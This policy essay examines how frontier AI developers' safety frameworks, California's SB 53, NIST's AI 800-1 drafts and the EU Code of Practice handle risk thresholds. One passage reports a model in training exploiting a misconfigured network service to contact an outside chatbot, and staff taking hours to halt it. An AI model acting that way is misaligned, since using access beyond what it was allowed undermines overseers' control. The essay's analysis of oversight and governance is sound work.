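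Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Version 3.4, the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with rules on how to select external reviewers and what access to give them. A separate section contains Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. Outsiders may well learn more about Anthropic's models, but they can no longer hold the company to a promise to pause. SaferAI gave the highest score in its study to version 2.2, which still included that promise.

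Other companies besides Anthropic have loosened their frameworks. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The revision also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clearest case of a company removing a limit is xAI, which included specific capability thresholds in its draft framework but left them out of the final version of August 2025. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's model Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations.

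### OpenAI rewrites its rules

OpenAI mostly tightened its safety practices in the second half of 2026. The company considered its framework, largely written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold and said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment.

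A few days earlier, Anthropic had said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The two companies had different models and evidence, so both could have been right. But each had judged itself by its own rule, which made the decisions hard for anyone else to compare.

Under OpenAI's new rules, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. Soon afterwards, on 20 September, a model in training exploited a misconfigured network service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. These details come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*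 (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and said a framework to codify this was still in progress. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had cut frontier training off from the internet and built a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI took these steps within about four months of the July breach. A European draft standard could have completed its public enquiry in that time, but its drafters probably could not have finished answering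 the comments.

OpenAI introduced the new rules quickly and has sole control over them, so it could relax any of them about as quickly. Its advisory group may review decisions at each stage, and its board committee oversees them, so the checks are largely internal. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published their own reports on the July breach, but outsiders can still find it hard to establish basic facts. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the group that assessed catastrophic risks, while OpenAI insisted that the team remained.

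### SB 53 and the published promise

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since 1 January 2026 according to TensorFeed, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The Act can therefore give legal force to commitments that a company wrote itself.

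SB 53 requires a company to describe in its framework how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but does not make any formal standard compulsory. The company may change its framework without outside approval, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. If the company in the biological-weapon case had published a precise threshold and released the model in breach of it, California could seek a fine. A company with a vague threshold would face much less risk of one. The fine is small for a leading developer, but lawyers will still prefer a vague threshold.

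OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document covering their legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) explained in May that its new public *Frontier Governance Framework* covers these obligations, while its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond them. The new document lists ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk management framework among its influences. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which SaferAI found less comprehensive than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Separate documents make it easier to see what each company accepts as a legal duty, but they may also leave its most demanding promises in the document that is harder to enforce.

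### What the companies want from a common standard

The companies don't argue that a dozen separate frameworks are enough. Anthropic says on its policy page that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", which implies that others could adopt its approach. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* urged the frontier laboratories to agree on shared safety principles. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* went further, calling for "harmonized legal frameworks" and arguing that voluntary commitments and individual company policies would not suffice.

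Industry groups already do some of the shared work. The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI helped to found, has published an analysis of the elements that company frameworks have in common. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a newer group, the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. OpenAI also takes part in the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. OpenAI appears to want formal standards for the general requirements and industry specifications for the details, much as Roberts and Ziosi recommend.

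The decision to stop development is the hardest part of a safety framework for companies to share. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026 that all frontier developers show they have adequate safeguards before their systems pass each of a series of agreed thresholds. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argues, much as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause, that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. If both companies are right, inside knowledge may help them write a good test, but it cannot protect a company that halts alone from falling behind. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold would lie and what evidence would be enough to pass it.

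## The case for public bodies that turn company practice into shared rules

A company that halts alone may fall behind its competitors, but a rule that also applies to them removes much of that disadvantage. A public body is well placed to write such a rule because it can ask companies what they have learned from testing their models, take comments from people with no product to sell, and publish a single text that anyone can read for free. It can also work faster than CEN and CENELEC because it does not need the votes of national standards organisations.

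Governments also have knowledge that companies lack. According to NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of NIST AI 800-1, information about chemical and biological weapons may be closely guarded, and an AI developer may have no access to the experts it needs to assess the risk. Government agencies can study such dangers in classified settings.

A public body, such as a government AI institute, could also test a draft standard with developers and offer it to ISO once the methods have settled. A standards body could keep a shared list of warning-sign capabilities for every company to include in its framework, such as the ability to give a novice significant help in making a pathogen. Companies could then no longer omit a danger they found awkward, though someone would still have to decide how much help counts as significant.

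### What NIST AI 800-1 recommends

The first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* came out in July 2024, nine months after President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for such guidance. The US AI Safety Institute, a new unit within NIST, wrote it and released a second draft in January 2025. Both drafts are voluntary and cover only misuse risk, the risk that people deliberately use a model to cause harm. They apply to large general-purpose models whose abilities could pose a serious risk to public safety.

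The January 2025 draft has seven objectives. Under each one NIST suggests practices, and for each practice it lists records that would show whether the developer had followed it.

| Objective | What NIST recommends | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Before training, predict the model's abilities from similar models, describe who might misuse it and how, and estimate the likelihood and harm | Which threats to list |
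| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | Match safeguards to the expected abilities and plan what to do if they prove inadequate | How much risk to tolerate |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) | Guard against thieves and insiders, and adjust or halt development if the danger of theft grows | Whether the model needs this protection |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | Test the model during and after training, and have specialists try to get past its safeguards | Which tests to run |
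| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployments | Add safeguards in proportion to the risk, and modify or delay a release if they are not enough | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Watch for misuse, prepare a response, and protect outside researchers who report flaws in good faith | When to restrict access |
| 7. Disclose misuse risk management practices | Publish regular reports on tests and safeguards, and report incidents of misuse | Which incidents to report, and what to withhold for security |

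NIST's guidance is more specific about testing than ISO/IEC 42001 is. NIST wants developers to draw out a model's best performance by adjusting prompts, adding software tools or training it further. If a real attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, the developer should allow for the difference when it interprets the results. The red team, the specialists who attack the safeguards, should have at least as much information about the model as an attacker would.

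Suppose the company whose new model gives a novice significant help towards a biological weapon had followed the January draft. Before training, it would have described the novice, the steps from plan to attack, and where a model might help. It would have estimated how much risk the model added beyond the tools the novice already had, including other AI models, and accounted for physical obstacles such as controls on materials. NIST recommends starting with cheap automated tests and moving to more expensive, more precise ones if the results are unclear or worrying. A trial with novices is one of the more expensive tests.

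After the trial, the company would add safeguards, have a red team attack them, and assess the remaining risk. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety, wider for severe or uncertain risks. If the company still could not manage the risk adequately, it would consider modifying or delaying the release. But the company would judge what was adequate by its own tolerance for risk, and the seven objectives contain no figure that anyone else could use to check that judgement. The company could show sensitive results to national security authorities, but it would not have to.

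### What changed between the two drafts

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main revisions made after more than 70 experts commented, including a stronger emphasis on marginal risk. In the July 2024 draft, NIST had already told developers to compare a model's help with other resources available to an attacker, but in the January draft it put the concept into the definition of the guidelines' scope. The comparison keeps developers from blaming a model for help that any library provides. But if every company includes AI models already on sale in its baseline, small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one.

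The institute also adapted the guidance to open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. Theft doesn't apply to weights that a developer gives away, so the institute changed the objective on theft to one on unauthorised access, with "if necessary" in its title. In July, NIST had warned in the main text that sharing weights can severely limit a developer's options for monitoring and responding to misuse. In January, it put a similar warning, that a model is hard to withdraw once its weights are public, in an appendix.

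A new section covers the rest of the supply chain, from cloud providers and app stores to auditors and users. Three new appendices cover measurement methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse.

NIST's list of revisions leaves out the one most important to a common rule. In July the institute had asked each developer to "identify a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable" and to define a threshold for every threat on its list. In January it dropped these thresholds and instead asked developers to match safeguards to the model's abilities and consider the risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances". The July draft had a developer facing too much risk decide whether to modify, delay or cancel a release, and the January draft left out cancelling. The institute had also told developers in July to rely on red teams of independent outside experts,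 but in January it made independence only one factor to consider.

The July draft would have been the better rule for the biological-weapon case. The company would still have chosen its own limit and could have revised it later, but it would have had to write down a limit for this threat. An outsider with access to the records could then have compared the trial's result with that limit. The January draft only requires the company to explain why it thinks its safeguards are adequate, and a good writer can do that after almost any result.

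### What the commenters wanted

Commenters on NIST's July draft disagreed. SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, stressed how little anyone can yet measure. It asked NIST to label a practice "aspirational" if there was no technical guidance for carrying it out, and objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike.

Others wanted the guidance to cover more. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the loss of human control over AI, welcomed the draft in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) but called for future guidance on accidents and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) recommended a mechanism for reporting incidents after release,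 and attention to misuse that spreads through networks of AI systems. IAPS, a policy think tank, proposed in its comments that NIST reorder the objectives to follow a model's life cycle, from before training to after an incident.

NIST partly met several of these requests. It concedes in the January draft that some objectives may not be achievable with current science, and it lets developers meet the objectives in whatever way they "deem appropriate and proportionate". The draft includes a practice on reporting misuse to incident databases and other developers, and a diagram that places the objectives in a model's life cycle, though their order hardly changed. The draft still doesn't cover accidents. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI and whose founders include IBM and Meta, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

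None of this proves that industry persuaded NIST to drop the thresholds. NIST may have concluded that nobody could yet set them well, which is close to what SIIA had told it. But NIST softened the text after an open consultation, so public comment alone does not protect a rule from the companies it is meant to govern. An open process still has an advantage over a closed committee, because anyone can compare the two drafts and see what was removed.

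NIST produced two full drafts of AI 800-1 in the 15 months after Biden's order, working much faster than JTC 21. Comments on the January draft closed on 15 March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. JTC 21, though slower, finished a standard on quality management.

### The US institute under a new government

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft came out. In June 2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, removing the word "safety". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a September 2026 order that told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence. The institute was renamed again after that order and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,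 or CAISSI.

The centre's other troubles are more serious. It lost a new director within days of his appointment in April 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Burke, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of NIST is now acting director. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

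The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told Burke that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, but a better-funded centre that keeps its results private would do little to help anyone check a company's claims.

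The centre has continued to publish on methods. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it invited comments on NIST AI 800-2, a draft about tests that software can run and score. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark made with the centre to assess the risks of AI models in chemistry.

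NIST can still bring together experts on the subject. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop that drew more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. They discussed attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction. NIST plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and to explore new resources for model developers.

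NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is the centre's draft that bears most directly on the biological-weapon case. It was released on 24 November 2026 and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" means how much a model improves what people can do, including the harm they can do. Two companies could now run trials with novices and get results that nobody can compare, because they recruited different people or gave them different tools. An agreed method would make the results comparable, so a later limit could refer to that method.

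In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which test results would cause concern, or whether every company gets the same treatment. Companies face no fine for breaking a voluntary rule, so compliance depends heavily on their concern for their reputation. They risk little damage to that reputation by ignoring a rule their critics have never seen.

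### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI models has a firmer legal basis, because the AI Act provides for it. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and more than 1,000 interested parties contributed, including AI companies, academics and campaign groups. The work began in September 2024, and the final text came out under ten months later, on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the member states judged it adequate a few weeks later. The code had a broader consultation than most company frameworks receive, but it did not go through the national votes that a European standard needs.

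The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. Each company that signs it must write a safety and security framework and give the AI Office access to it. Every framework must cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each danger, the company defines tiers of risk by measurable abilities, including at least one tier its model has not yet reached. It must explain how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable and what safeguards it will apply.

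Much of the Code comes from the companies' own frameworks, with their capability thresholds and matching safeguards. It turns what some companies had chosen to do into a common pattern, and it requires measurable tiers, which addresses the worst gap SaferAI found when it graded twelve frameworks. Before putting a model on the market, a company must also send the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for going ahead, and it must report serious incidents.

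In the biological-weapon case, the company would have to assess how much its model helps with such weapons and compare the result, with a margin for error, to a tier it had already defined. If the risk was unacceptable by its own criteria, it could not release the model until it had reduced that risk. It would also have to report its findings to a public authority, which neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor NIST's guidance requires.

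The company would still set its own threshold, but it would have to defend a lenient one to the Commission, whose complaints are harder to dismiss than a critic's. The Commission can demand information, test the model itself and, for a breach of the Act, fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show the Commission by other means that it does.

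Under the Act, developers may rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission has chosen to test the Code in practice before it requests a standard for general-purpose models. That makes sense while the methods are changing, because experience with the Code should show which parts are stable enough for a committee to adopt. But if the Commission sent a request in early 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the standard would not have legal effect until around the middle of 2030. By then, several generations of models would have come out under a Code that its drafters meant to be temporary.

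### Rules that depend on the government of the day

One objection to public rule-writing is that governments change. Companies may hesitate to build their procedures around guidance that the next president could abandon. In the United States, the order behind NIST AI 800-1 lasted less than 15 months, and the body that wrote the guidance has been renamed twice. No election could have done the same to ISO, because its members come from many countries. A government that wants its own AI industry to win also has a reason to go easy on it.

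The objection is weaker against the EU Code. A new Commission could appoint different experts or enforce the Code more gently, but the duties behind it are in a regulation that can change only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree. Their postponement of the deadlines for high-risk systems shows that they, too, can be pressured. But that change went through a public legislative process, and companies and campaigners could read the new dates in the amended law.

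NIST dropped its per-threat thresholds while Biden, whose order had commissioned the guidance, was still in office, so a change of government cannot explain everything that went wrong in the United States. A statute could protect the centre from some of what came later, for example by giving its director a fixed term and requiring it to publish its test results. But it could not supply the missing threshold, which NIST left to the companies in both drafts, as the EU's experts did in the Code.
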